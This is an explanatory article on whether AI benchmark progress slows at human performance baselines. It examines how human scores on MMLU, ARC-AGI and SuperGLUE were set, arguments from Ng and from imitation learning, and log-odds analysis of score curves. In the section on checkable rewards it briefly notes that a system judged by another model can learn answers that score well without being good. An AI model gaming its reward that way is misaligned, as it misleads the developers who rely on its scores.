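# Whether AI Benchmark Progress Slows at Human Performance Levels

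## Progress curves and the human scores drawn across them

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare AI systems on the same test. For example, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and a system's score is the percentage it answers correctly.

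The frontier score on a benchmark is the best score that any AI system has reached by a given date. A progress curve plots the frontier score against time. The curve can rise or stay level but cannot fall, because the frontier score is a record. Chart-makers often add a horizontal line for a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark. The crossing is the date on which the frontier score first passes that line.

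Many progress curves climb steeply, reach the human line and then seem to flatten. Human ability may be a real barrier for AI, perhaps because the systems learn from material that people wrote. But scores cannot go above 100%, some answer keys contain errors, and the last questions a system still gets wrong tend to be the hardest. Any of these would also flatten a curve, even without a barrier at the human level. Telling these explanations apart first requires knowing how the charts work and where their human scores come from.

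### How the best-known chart works

The chart most people have in mind comes from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a platform where people write test questions designed to fool current models. It plots progress on popular benchmarks of different ages on the same axes, with human performance as a horizontal line at zero. The paper argued that machine-learning systems once took decades to pass estimates of human performance on a benchmark, but by 2021 routinely did so within a few years. The usual example was GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests from 2018. Its makers thought that solving it was beyond the methods of the day, but it saturated within a year, meaning that the top systems scored so close to the highest possible mark that their scores no longer distinguished them.

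In 2023 Douwe Kiela and three co-authors redrew the chart for newer language-model benchmarks in a post on the blog of Contextual AI, an AI company, and explained the arithmetic. Benchmarks start from different scores and have different human baselines, so the raw percentages would not line up. For each benchmark they took the best score in the paper that introduced it as the starting point, *S*, and the human score, *H*. They then converted every later result, *X*, as follows:

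$$\text{plotted value} = \frac{X - H}{|S - H|}$$

The starting score lands at −1 and the human score at 0, whatever the benchmark.

On a benchmark with a starting score of 40% and a human score of 90%, the denominator is 50. A system that scores 65% plots at −0.5, halfway from the starting score to the human score, and one that scores 95% plots at +0.1. A perfect score plots at (100 − 90) / 50 = +0.2, the maximum. The distance on the chart from the starting score to the human line is therefore five times the distance from the human line to the maximum.

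The highest possible point on the chart is (100 − *H*) / (*H* − *S*), where *H* is the human score and *S* is the starting score. With a human score of 60% and a starting score of 40%, a perfect system would plot at +2, well above the human line at 0. The maximum falls as the human score rises, and at 100% it is zero, so the curve cannot go past the human line.

The formula only shifts and stretches each curve, so it cannot create or remove a bend (a fall in the rate of progress). But it puts each benchmark's 100% mark at a different height, and the chart shows the human line without showing those marks. A curve that flattens because scores are approaching 100% will therefore look as if it is flattening just above the human line.

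Progress curves also end early because interest moves to new benchmarks. *Dynatask* (2022), a paper on tools for building benchmarks, says that once models do very well on the benchmark a research community has adopted, somebody usually makes another to push progress further. As a result, there is often little data from well after models passed the human score.

### What "progress bends at the human level" can mean

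People who say this may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The mildest claim is that the raw frontier score gains fewer percentage points a year near the human baseline than it did on the way up. Charts of many benchmarks show this slowdown, but it must eventually happen on any test with a maximum score, so on its own it is weak evidence about AI.

A bend in latent ability is a much more interesting claim than a bend in raw scores. Latent ability is the underlying skill, estimated from scores with a statistical model, on a scale with no upper limit. Under the simplest such model, with all questions equally hard, moving from 98% to 99% takes about as much added ability as moving from 60% to 75%. A raw-score curve can therefore bend near the top of a test while the systems' ability keeps growing as fast as before.

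The strongest claim, that progress stops at the human score, is also the easiest to refute, because one system clearly above that score is enough. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) found many such systems on the leaderboards of the main language-understanding benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, the ten-task successor to GLUE, AI systems beat the human baseline on six tasks. On two of the remaining four, the human baseline was 100%, so no system could have beaten it. On the two versions of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the best systems outscored people by 8.3 and 4.1 percentage points.

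That settles the question if the human scores are sound, but Tedeschi and colleagues mainly argue that they often are not. Kiela and colleagues had already added the same caution to their own chart, noting the "narrow criteria used to define human performance".

### Two benchmarks and the people behind their lines

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU and reported two human baselines 55 points apart. The researchers recruited people without special training on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and they scored 34.5%. Blind guessing would earn 25%, since each question has four options. The other baseline, 89.8%, represents experts.

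The 89.8% is an estimate that combines the scores of strong candidates in 57 subjects, and no group of experts took the test to produce it. Many of MMLU's questions come from practice material for real examinations, and for these Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which is about 87% for the United States medical licensing exam. Where they had no such figure, they made what they call an "educated guess". A doctor who scored 87% on the medical questions would presumably do much worse on law, so probably no one person would score 89.8% on the whole test.

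The choice between these two lines also determines whether Kiela's formula works as intended. The best system in the MMLU paper, UnifiedQA, scored 48.9%. Against the expert estimate, it plots at −1, as it should, and a perfect score plots at about +0.25. Against the crowd workers, UnifiedQA plots at +1, already past the human line when the benchmark came out, and a perfect score plots at about +4.5.

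ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet designed the puzzles in 2019 to be easy for people and hard for machines, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs contests on them. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which gathers human baselines from the literature, gives 77% for average individuals on ARC-AGI-1 and 98% for a "human panel". Neither figure quite matches the original papers.

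The 77% almost certainly comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which tested 1,729 crowd workers. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training puzzles and 400 harder public evaluation puzzles. The workers averaged 76.2% on the training puzzles (73.3% to 77.2%, depending on how dropouts are treated) and 64.2% on the evaluation puzzles. Both averages allow three attempts per puzzle. The contests allow AI systems two, and with two attempts the workers' evaluation average falls to 60.2%.

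People scored 77% on the easier puzzles with an extra try. Leaderboard scores for AI systems come from hidden puzzles that resemble the harder set, and the contest organisers believe the fully private ones are harder still. A like-for-like line for the average crowd worker would be at about 60%, or somewhat lower.

The 98% is one person's score. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people tried the private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. Together they solved every puzzle, so a panel of the two would have scored 100%. The report doesn't identify them or explain how the organisers picked them. The Policy Lab's table describes its panel as at least two participants solving some part of each puzzle within two attempts, but that is the rule for including puzzles in the successor benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *ARC-AGI-2*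 that the older benchmark never had an official human baseline measured under consistent conditions on its hidden puzzles.

Even a single well-documented experiment can produce human baselines that are far apart. In the *H-ARC* data, the average worker solved 64.2% of the evaluation puzzles, but 98.8% of puzzles were solved by at least one of the roughly ten workers who saw them. LeGris and colleagues treat the first figure as a measure of how a typical paid worker performs and the second as a measure of whether people can solve the puzzles at all.

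ARC-AGI-2's organisers advertise that people can solve 100% of its tasks, which is easy to mistake for a typical person's score. The 100% follows from the selection rule, because they admitted a puzzle only if at least two people had solved some part of it. Individual attempts on the admitted puzzles succeeded 66% of the time.

### What moves a human score

The reliability of a human score depends on both the number of people tested and the number of questions. For the MATH benchmark of competition problems, the Policy Lab's table lists scores of 40% for one computer-science doctoral student and 90% for one three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and uses each person to represent a whole class of people.

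Even careful testers get imprecise human scores when they use few questions. For most SuperGLUE tasks, the benchmark's makers tested people on 100 random questions, while AI systems answered the full test set. On BoolQ, a task of yes-or-no questions, those 100 questions were 3% of the test, and people scored 89.0%. Ordinary sampling error on that score is about six points either way. The five best systems that Tedeschi and colleagues list scored between 90.5% and 92.4%, which is above the human score but within its margin of error, so it is unclear whether they had passed the human level.

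How researchers combine people's answers can affect the human score more than who the people are. On most SuperGLUE tasks, the human score is a majority vote, usually of five workers. On WiC, where the question is whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it is the average of individual scores, 80%. If five people are each right 80% of the time on a two-way choice and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time. Real people share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but a majority vote would probably still have raised the human score on WiC well above 80%. The best system on the leaderboard, at 77.7%, would then have looked much further from human performance.

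Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay also lowered some of the human scores by weakening motivation, though they ran no experiment to show it. They found pay ranging from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, a reading task where systems beat people comfortably, to $23.75 an hour on the tasks that the SuperGLUE team ran itself. Nobody reported the pay for MultiRC, another reading task, where people got 18.2% of the true-or-false judgements wrong.

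LeGris and colleagues make the same point about their own ARC workers, who received $10 and a possible $1 bonus. They write that the workers' averages show how an internet worker "will typically do at the given pay rate". About a quarter of the people working on the evaluation puzzles left before finishing, so the estimate of 64.2% has a range of 55.9% to 68.9%.

Better pay does not solve the problem, because how people are paid also matters. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers paid participants $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. This gave participants a reason to skip hard puzzles and move on to easier ones. The organisers counted a puzzle as attempted if someone had looked at it for more than five seconds, so skipping it after that lowered the human success rate.

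Time limits vary just as widely. Workers on the first SQuAD had a recommended time of two minutes for five questions, while the teams of mathematicians who set one human score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had four and a half hours.

Those mathematicians also had the internet, and access to tools is the condition that is most easily left out of baselines. Human scores measure different things depending on whether people could look things up and how good their interface was. The ARC workers built their answers by colouring squares on a screen, with buttons for copying and filling areas, and LeGris and colleagues added an undo button missing from earlier versions. For its third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tried to remove the mismatch between human and AI test conditions. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests on 458 members of the public, who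 received the same instructions as the AI systems and one try at each game.

People with apparently similar qualifications can still score differently. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Native-speaking crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English scored 68.5%, and those who claimed no expertise scored 69.0%. Local students who were not native speakers but had a background in the subject scored 80.8%. The paper's explanation is that the recruitment website never made clear what "expertise" meant. A model scoring 75% would be above or below human level depending on which "experts" it was compared with.

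Published baselines mostly omit these details, so readers cannot correct for them. In a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wei and colleagues examined how AI evaluations use human baselines. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary, they concluded that existing baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI, and proposed a checklist for future ones.

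*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge, asks for much the same things: how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, which resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three gave some of the details, but many were incomplete. That finding covers evaluation reporting as a whole, not just human baselines.

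### How the choice of line moves the crossing

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that can spend a great deal of computation on each problem, raised the frontier score on ARC-AGI-1 sharply. The best score in the contest that had ended a month earlier was 55.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two results on the semi-private puzzles, 75.7% within the leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Whether o3 crossed the human level depends on the row one reads:

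| Human line | Where the score comes from | o3 at 75.7% | o3 at 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.2% | Average crowd worker, harder public puzzles, two attempts | above | above |
| 64.2% | The same workers, three attempts | above | above |
| 76.2% | Average crowd worker, easier training puzzles, three attempts | below | above |
| 98% | The better of two testers, private puzzles | below | below |

A system by Akyürek and colleagues had arguably passed the human score even earlier, with 62.8% on the public evaluation puzzles, where crowd workers given two attempts averaged 60.2%. But it scored only 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles, and the contest organisers treat a gap of more than ten points between the two sets as a sign that a system is fitted too closely to the public one.

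The frontier score on ARC-AGI-1 rose so fast that it crossed most of these lines within weeks of each other. On MMLU the crossings were further apart. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, scored 43.9% in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so AI had passed the crowd-worker line before the test was public but was still 46 points below the expert estimate. The Policy Lab, which places human groups and models on a common scale, dates AI passing average people to December 2022 and specialists to May 2025.

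The choice of human baseline also determines whether a plateau counts as being at the human level. If the frontier score on MMLU levels off at around 90%, progress would have slowed on reaching human performance relative to the expert estimate. Relative to the crowd workers, the same scores would have risen 55 points past the human level and slowed only when 10 points were left to gain.

Plausible human baselines for ARC-AGI-1 range from about 60% to 98%, so a progress curve that levelled off almost anywhere in the upper part of the scale would be near one of them. Baselines can also change later. In 2026, ARC Prize changed the human standard for ARC-AGI-3 from the second-best player on each level to the median player, because one lucky run could set the standard. A curve that flattens near a human baseline is therefore weak evidence of a barrier at human level unless whoever set the baseline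 chose the group of people before seeing where the curve flattened.

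## Why progress might slow at the human level

A flat stretch near a human baseline is better evidence of a barrier if there are reasons, independent of the charts, to expect one there. Researchers have offered two main arguments. The computer scientist Andrew Ng teaches that people become much less useful for improving a system once it outperforms them. Others argue that because language models learn from human writing, their skill should level off near that of the writers.

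### Ng's argument that human help runs out

In his course, Ng sketches a system's accuracy against the months or years people have worked on a problem. The curve rises quickly until it reaches human performance, then more slowly as it nears a limit that no system can pass.

That limit is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any system could achieve from the information in its input. It is above zero whenever the input leaves the answer uncertain. Suppose that 90% of patients whose X-rays look a certain way have a fracture and 10% do not. A system that sees only the image can do no better than answer "fracture" every time, and it will be wrong about 10% of these patients. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs:

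$$\text{Bayes error} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* is a possible answer, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* is correct for that input.

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a draft textbook for engineers, describes three ways people can help improve a system that still performs worse than they do. They can label examples that it gets wrong. They can also study its mistakes. If a speech recogniser writes "a pear of apples", for example, an engineer can work out how she knew the speaker meant "pair". Finally, they can use their own error rate to estimate how much the system could improve. If a person errs 2% of the time, the Bayes error (the lowest achievable error rate) is at most 2%, so a system that errs 10% of the time has at least eight percentage points of avoidable error.

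People can help less once the system outperforms them. Their labels contain more mistakes than its answers, and engineers struggle to find examples that the system clearly got wrong. Engineers also can no longer tell how much of the remaining error is avoidable. Ng's course gives a numerical example of this.

In one example, a team of people who debate each case is wrong 0.5% of the time, and a person working alone is wrong 1% of the time. The system is wrong on 0.6% of its training examples and 0.8% of new ones. If the team's 0.5% is used as an estimate of the Bayes error, the lowest error rate possible, the system has 0.1 percentage points of avoidable bias, or error it could remove by fitting the task better. It also has 0.2 points of variance, the extra error it makes on new examples. Variance is the larger problem, so the engineers should work on it first, perhaps by collecting more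 data.

Now suppose the system's error rate falls to 0.3% on its training examples and 0.4% on new ones. The variance is 0.1 points, but the team can't calculate the avoidable bias, because its 0.5% estimate of the Bayes error is clearly too high. If the true Bayes error is 0.3%, there is no bias left to remove, but if it is 0.1%, the avoidable bias is 0.2 points, twice the variance, and the engineers should be working on bias. They have to guess, so some of their effort will go to the wrong problem.

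Ng claims only that progress is "usually slower" past the human level. He presents this as a practical rule, using made-up figures for teaching and no measured curves.

In one of Ng's examples, people with only basic training misread 15% of X-rays, junior doctors 10%, experienced doctors 5% and a small team of doctors 2%. Ng takes 2% as the human level because the Bayes error cannot be higher than a rate somebody has already achieved. A system that has just passed the junior doctors can still learn from the experienced ones and from the team. By this reasoning, progress should slow near the error rate of the best available panel, not necessarily at a baseline set by crowd workers.

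Progress should also slow gradually, as engineers run out of the kinds of example on which people still do better than the system. In another of his examples, people mishear 10% of a set of noisy recordings and the system only 8%, but people are still better at following very fast speech. Engineers can keep collecting human transcripts of the fast speech and using the human score on it as a target.

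Part of the argument does not apply to tasks where the data already contains the answers. Machines are better than people at predicting how long a delivery will take and deciding whether to approve a loan, and Ng points out in his course that such systems learn from very large sets of database records. The records show whether a borrower repaid, so no human has to label them, and a system can keep learning from them after it outperforms every loan officer.

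### Whether human error is close to the lowest possible

If people's error rate is already close to the Bayes error, the lowest rate the input allows, a system that matches them has little left to gain. This is most plausible for perception. *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error* (2019), a paper on how image quality affects human labelling, describes how researchers usually treat the lowest error rate of human experts, such as the average of the top five specialists in a field, as a good approximation of the Bayes error. Strictly, the experts' rate shows only that the Bayes error is no higher.

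Researchers can also estimate the Bayes error without a human score. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) does this for two-way choices, using labels that record how uncertain each answer is. If 70% of labellers call a picture a cat and 30% call it a dog, the best possible system labels it a cat and disagrees with a randomly chosen labeller 30% of the time. Averaging the minority share over all the pictures gives the estimate. By this method, image-recognition networks such as the Vision Transformer may have reached the limit on some benchmark datasets, or be about to. Progress on those datasets would then have to level off.

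When people write the answer key, the limit near human performance is a limit on agreeing with human labels. Ng gives an example from factory inspection in his newsletter piece *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*. If one person labels photographs of scratched phones to create the answer key, and a second person disagrees on one photograph in ten, human performance is 90%. The labellers may agree that scratches under 1 mm do not count and that those over 3 mm do, but differ on those in between. Once they settle on a threshold of, say, 1.5 mm, the human score rises, and a system that learns from the cleaner labels improves too.

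When people's labels define the correct answers, the human score and the highest attainable score rise and fall together because both depend on how consistently people label. The link is much weaker when the correct answers come from a source other than human judgment. For example, if X-rays are labeled using biopsy results, they may contain signs of cancer that doctors miss but a system could learn to use.

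People can sometimes estimate a system's accuracy even when they cannot see its mistakes. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) showed how to do this using only imperfect human labels, without knowing the true answers. When two people give different answers, at most one of them is right, so two labellers who disagree on 10% of items cannot average more than 95% accuracy. Putting a lower limit on the system's accuracy is harder and requires further assumptions. Under their assumptions, Xu and colleagues found that several language-processing models were superhuman with high probability. Their method can show that a system has passed people, but it does not supply the better labels that would help the system improve further.

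### The imitation argument

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. *On the future of language models* (2023), a post on two internet forums, argues that a plain language model gets its abilities by emulating human writing, so its progress should slow somewhere near peak human performance. It responds to the common view that nothing is special about the human level, and that a system improving quickly towards it should soon be far past it.

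In the comments, the writer clarified that larger models might do some superhuman things, but that the trend would break near the human level because the mechanism behind it stops working there, and whatever replaced it would probably produce slightly slower progress. The prediction is about latent ability. It applies to what a model learns from its training text, such as knowledge of the law or skill at giving strategic advice, but not to abilities of the training process itself, such as learning a language in the first place.

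*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, makes the same point about a model that learns from examples when to search for more information. Every example comes from a person or a stronger model. A perfect imitator would match that demonstrator, and more examples of the same quality could not improve it further.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, describe two further limits. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that progress from such data alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they give no figures. They also argue that human ratings limit progress, because a system cannot learn strategies that an expert undervalues if the expert judges each proposal before anyone tries it. They call this an "impenetrable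 ceiling", and it would hold even for a system that no longer copied human writing.

For pure imitation, the ceiling has a proof. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider *k* experts who each label an equal share of the examples, and a model with unlimited data that learns to answer exactly as the mixture of experts would. The model's expected reward *R* is then the average of the experts' rewards, and an average cannot be higher than its largest member:

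$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(\text{expert}_i)$$

The proof assumes that the model gives each answer as often as the experts do. But developers often set a low "temperature", which makes a model favour its most probable answer. If an expert plays the best chess move 70% of the time and otherwise moves at random, a model that copies the whole pattern blunders as often as the expert, while a model that always plays the expert's most frequent move plays the best move every time. When a model learns from many experts, a low temperature works like a majority vote among them.

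Zhang and colleagues tested whether chess models can outperform the players they learn from, using about a billion games from a public server. They trained each model only on games between players below a maximum rating, then measured its strength against a chess program. At a very low sampling temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in the games.

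Voting among players removes the mistakes that differ from player to player but keeps the ones they share, so the gain is limited. A system trained by imitation could surpass the best player it learned from, but by a margin that depends on the players it imitates. Its progress would still slow, at a level somewhere above theirs.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The imitation argument assumes that a model needs only the writer's skill to predict the writer's words. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that this is false. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Writing the list takes only multiplication, but predicting the end of a line from its beginning requires factoring the product, which is far harder. Similarly, a scientist writes a results section after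 seeing the results, but a model has to work out the results to predict the section well.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a medical example. Doctors who do not understand a new disease record each patient's history and symptoms. A model that learns to predict the next line of these records more and more accurately will eventually need something like a theory of the disease, even though none of the doctors had one.

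*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) gives direct evidence that models can pass people at prediction. Members of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked 60 people to guess the next token in web pages. They were right in 29% of 18,530 guesses, compared with 49% for GPT-3 on the same material. A model with 125 million parameters, tiny for its time, beat all but one of the participants. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses did no better than the rest, so practice did not seem to help much.

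The result also weakens the inference that better prediction leads to better performance on other tasks. These models were far better than people at prediction, yet many of them still wrote worse. The Redwood researchers point out that much of next-token prediction is guessing sentence structure and word choice, which is of little use in other tasks.

Critics of Yudkowsky's post argued that although training always rewards better prediction, the reward does not show how much a real model will learn. One critic proposed a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the other's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, yet a system trained on the game would probably win only a third of the time. Yudkowsky's argument defeats the claim that human text sets a hard limit on skill, but it leaves open whether models would slow down near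 the human level in practice, since copying human reasoning is the easy way to improve up to that level and there is no similarly easy way to improve beyond it.

### Learning from results that a program can check

Developers no longer build language models by imitation alone, and one reviewer of Yudkowsky's post called the question of a model trained only on human text "academic in 2024". Developers also use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which the model produces its own attempts and a program tests whether they succeeded. This requires a way to recognise a correct result, but nobody needs to know how to solve the problem.

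Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek believed that human examples cap a model's performance. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how they trained one version of their model, R1-Zero, without any human-written solutions after the initial text-prediction stage. The model made 16 attempts at each question, a program checked the final answers, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, the model's score rose during training from 15.6%, which was below the average contestant's score, to 77.9%, which was far above it.

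That result only passes an average, so it is weak evidence of how AI compares with the best contestants. Silver and Sutton's main example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, goes further beyond the human data. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more, which a proof-checking program verified. AlphaProof was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

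The method depends on a reliable way to check answers. R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which it was not trained on in this way. DeepSeek avoided using a second model as the judge for reasoning tasks, because over long training a system can learn to produce answers that score well without being good. It had to use one for general helpfulness, and it limited those rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. Silver and Sutton's warning about human ratings still applies to work of that kind. They propose rewarding measured consequences, such as a student's exam results rather than an expert's opinion of the lesson.

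*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, assumes for planning purposes that AI progress will not stop at the level of the most capable people. The researchers looked for principled arguments that it would and found none, though they describe this evidence as "somewhat anecdotal". Ng and the forum post predict a slowdown rather than a stop, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The remaining dispute is whether progress is slower with the methods that replace imitation than it was with imitation.

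### What each explanation predicts

Comparing benchmarks with different expert scores offers a way to test these ideas. If experts score 60% on one benchmark and 95% on another, a barrier at the expert level should slow AI progress near 60% on the first and near 95% on the second. If the only limit is that scores can't exceed 100%, progress should slow near 100% on both.

Testing a stronger group of people on the same benchmark raises the human baseline but does not change the AI systems. Any real barrier to their progress should therefore stay at the same score, unless the stronger group also begins to supply labels, ratings or training text.

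| Explanation | Where the bend appears | On which tasks | Does it follow the human line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can no longer help the system improve | Latent ability | Tasks that rely on human labels, such as recognising images and speech | Yes, for the best people available to the developers |
| Human error is close to the Bayes error | Raw score; ability may keep growing | Perception, especially where the answers are human judgements | Yes, when clearer inputs or more consistent labels raise both |
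| Models imitate human writers | Latent ability | Skills that models learn mainly from human text | It follows the skill of the writers, perhaps somewhat above it |
| Human raters decide what counts as good | Latent ability | Open-ended work such as advice and writing | It follows what the raters can recognise |
| Checkable rewards replace human examples | No bend at the human level | Mathematics, code and games | No |
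| Scores cannot pass 100% | Raw score only | Any benchmark with a maximum score | No, it stays near the maximum |
| Some questions are faulty | Raw score only | Benchmarks with errors in the questions or answer key | No, it depends on the share of faulty questions |
| Hard tasks are left until last | Raw score only | Benchmarks that mix easy and very hard questions | No, it comes where the hard questions begin |

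## How a percentage score flattens while ability keeps growing

If AI systems improved at a constant rate, their percentage scores would still rise more slowly as they approached 100%. On most benchmarks, the human baseline falls in the range where this slowing happens. Simple arithmetic shows how much slowing to expect at any score, and anyone claiming a barrier at the human level has to show more slowing than that.

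### How steady progress makes an S-shaped curve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate a system's score to its ability with this formula:

$$s = \sigma(\alpha(C - D)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here *s* is the score as a share between 0 and 1, *C* is the system's latent ability, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α sets how strongly the score responds to ability. It is small when a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard questions, because the score then rises gradually over a wide range of ability. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then flattens towards a limit.

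Ho and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, chose a sigmoid for its simplicity. They assume that a score rises roughly in proportion to ability, except that a system far too weak for the benchmark gets 0% and one far too strong gets 100%. They expect smooth transitions between these ranges, and a sigmoid is a convenient smooth curve.

Rearranging the formula gives

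$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \alpha(C - D)$$

The left side is the log-odds of the score, the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong. If ability *C* grows by the same amount every year, the log-odds rise in a straight line while the score itself traces an S. Suppose that a system starts at 50% and gains one log-odds unit a year:

| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain over the year | Share wrong |
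|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 23 points | 27% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 15 points | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 7 points | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 3 points | 2% |

If experts score 88% on this benchmark, the system reaches their level at the end of year 2. It gained 15 points in the year before the crossing and gains 7 in the year after. On a chart with a human line at 88%, progress seems to halve at the human level, although ability is growing as fast as before. Progress would seem to speed up if it were measured by the percentage drop in wrong answers, which is 46% in the first year and 62% in the fourth.

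Calculus gives the speed of the raw score at any point on the curve:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha \, \frac{dC}{dt} \, s(1-s)$$

The factor *s*(1 − *s*) is largest at a score of 50%, where it equals 0.25. At 70%, the score climbs at 84% of its peak speed, at 90% it climbs at 36%, and at 95% at 19%. A small gain in ability mostly affects questions that the system was already getting right some of the time, and few such questions remain near the top of the scale.

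Changing the slope α or the rate of progress multiplies the speed by the same factor at every score, so these percentages do not depend on either. A benchmark that AI systems master in six months slows by the same proportion at a score of 90% as one that takes them six years.

### Where the human line falls on the curve

How much a score slows as it passes the human baseline therefore depends on how high that baseline is. On ARC-AGI-1, the average crowd worker scored 60.2%, a level at which an AI's score should still be climbing at 96% of its peak speed. The better of the two testers scored 98%, where the speed should be down to 8%. If ability grew steadily, the score would pass the crowd workers' average with no visible bend and then seem to stall at the better tester's level.

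Human baselines tend to be high, partly because many benchmark-makers, like the designer of ARC-AGI-1, want questions that people can answer. By default, one should expect scores to flatten near a high baseline, even without any special difficulty at the human level.

The percentage scale and a true barrier slow a score at different points. In the example above, the yearly gain dropped from 23 points to 15 before the system matched the experts' score, because the scale starts to shrink gains at 50%, whatever people score. A barrier at 88% would leave the curve on its normal path until it reached 88%, and only then slow it further.

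When the human baseline is below 50%, a system whose ability grows steadily should gain percentage points faster just after passing the baseline than just before. If crowd workers score 27%, a system gaining one log-odds unit a year gains 15 points in the year before it passes them and 23 in the year after. If scores instead rose more slowly just above such a low baseline, that would be much better evidence of a barrier than the usual flattening at 90%.

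### Testing for a bend at the crossing

The formula suggests a test, which has four steps:

1. Choose the human baseline and find the crossing date before looking at the shape of the curve.
2. Correct every frontier score for guessing and for the ceiling, the highest score a perfect system could get.
3. Convert the corrected scores to log-odds.
4. Measure the slope of the log-odds against time before the crossing and after it, and compare the two.

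The correction in step 2 rescales the score so that blind guessing gives 0% and a perfect system gives 100%:

$$p = \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{guessing score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{guessing score}}$$

Suppose a benchmark of four-option questions has a guessing score of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, and the frontier score in successive years is 60%, 76%, 87%, 92% and 94%. The yearly gain shrinks from 16 points to 2. Rescaled so that guessing counts as 0% and the ceiling as 100%, the scores are about 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Their log-odds rise by about 1 each year, so this benchmark gives no evidence that ability grew more slowly.

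The rule about speed also applies to the corrected score. Correcting only for guessing lowers the 89.8% expert estimate on MMLU to 86%, where the score should climb at 47% of its peak speed.

Skipping the guessing correction understates early progress. If a system on a four-option benchmark starts by knowing 12% of the answers, and its true log-odds rise by one unit a year, the uncorrected log-odds rise by 0.47, 0.71, 0.87 and 0.94 in the first four years. This makes the slope before the system passes human level too low, which could hide a real slowdown afterward.

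A ceiling set too high does more harm, because it creates a bend exactly where people look for one. Suppose that 6% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, so its true ceiling is 94%, and an analyst assumes 100%:

| Year | Raw score | True gain in log-odds | Apparent gain with a 100% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | | |
| 1 | 69% | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 83% | 1 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 90% | 1 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 92% | 1 | 0.34 |

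The apparent rate of progress falls by almost two-thirds over four years, even though ability never slows. If experts score 83%, an analyst would find slopes of about 0.85 before scores pass that level and 0.46 after, and report a clear bend at the human level.

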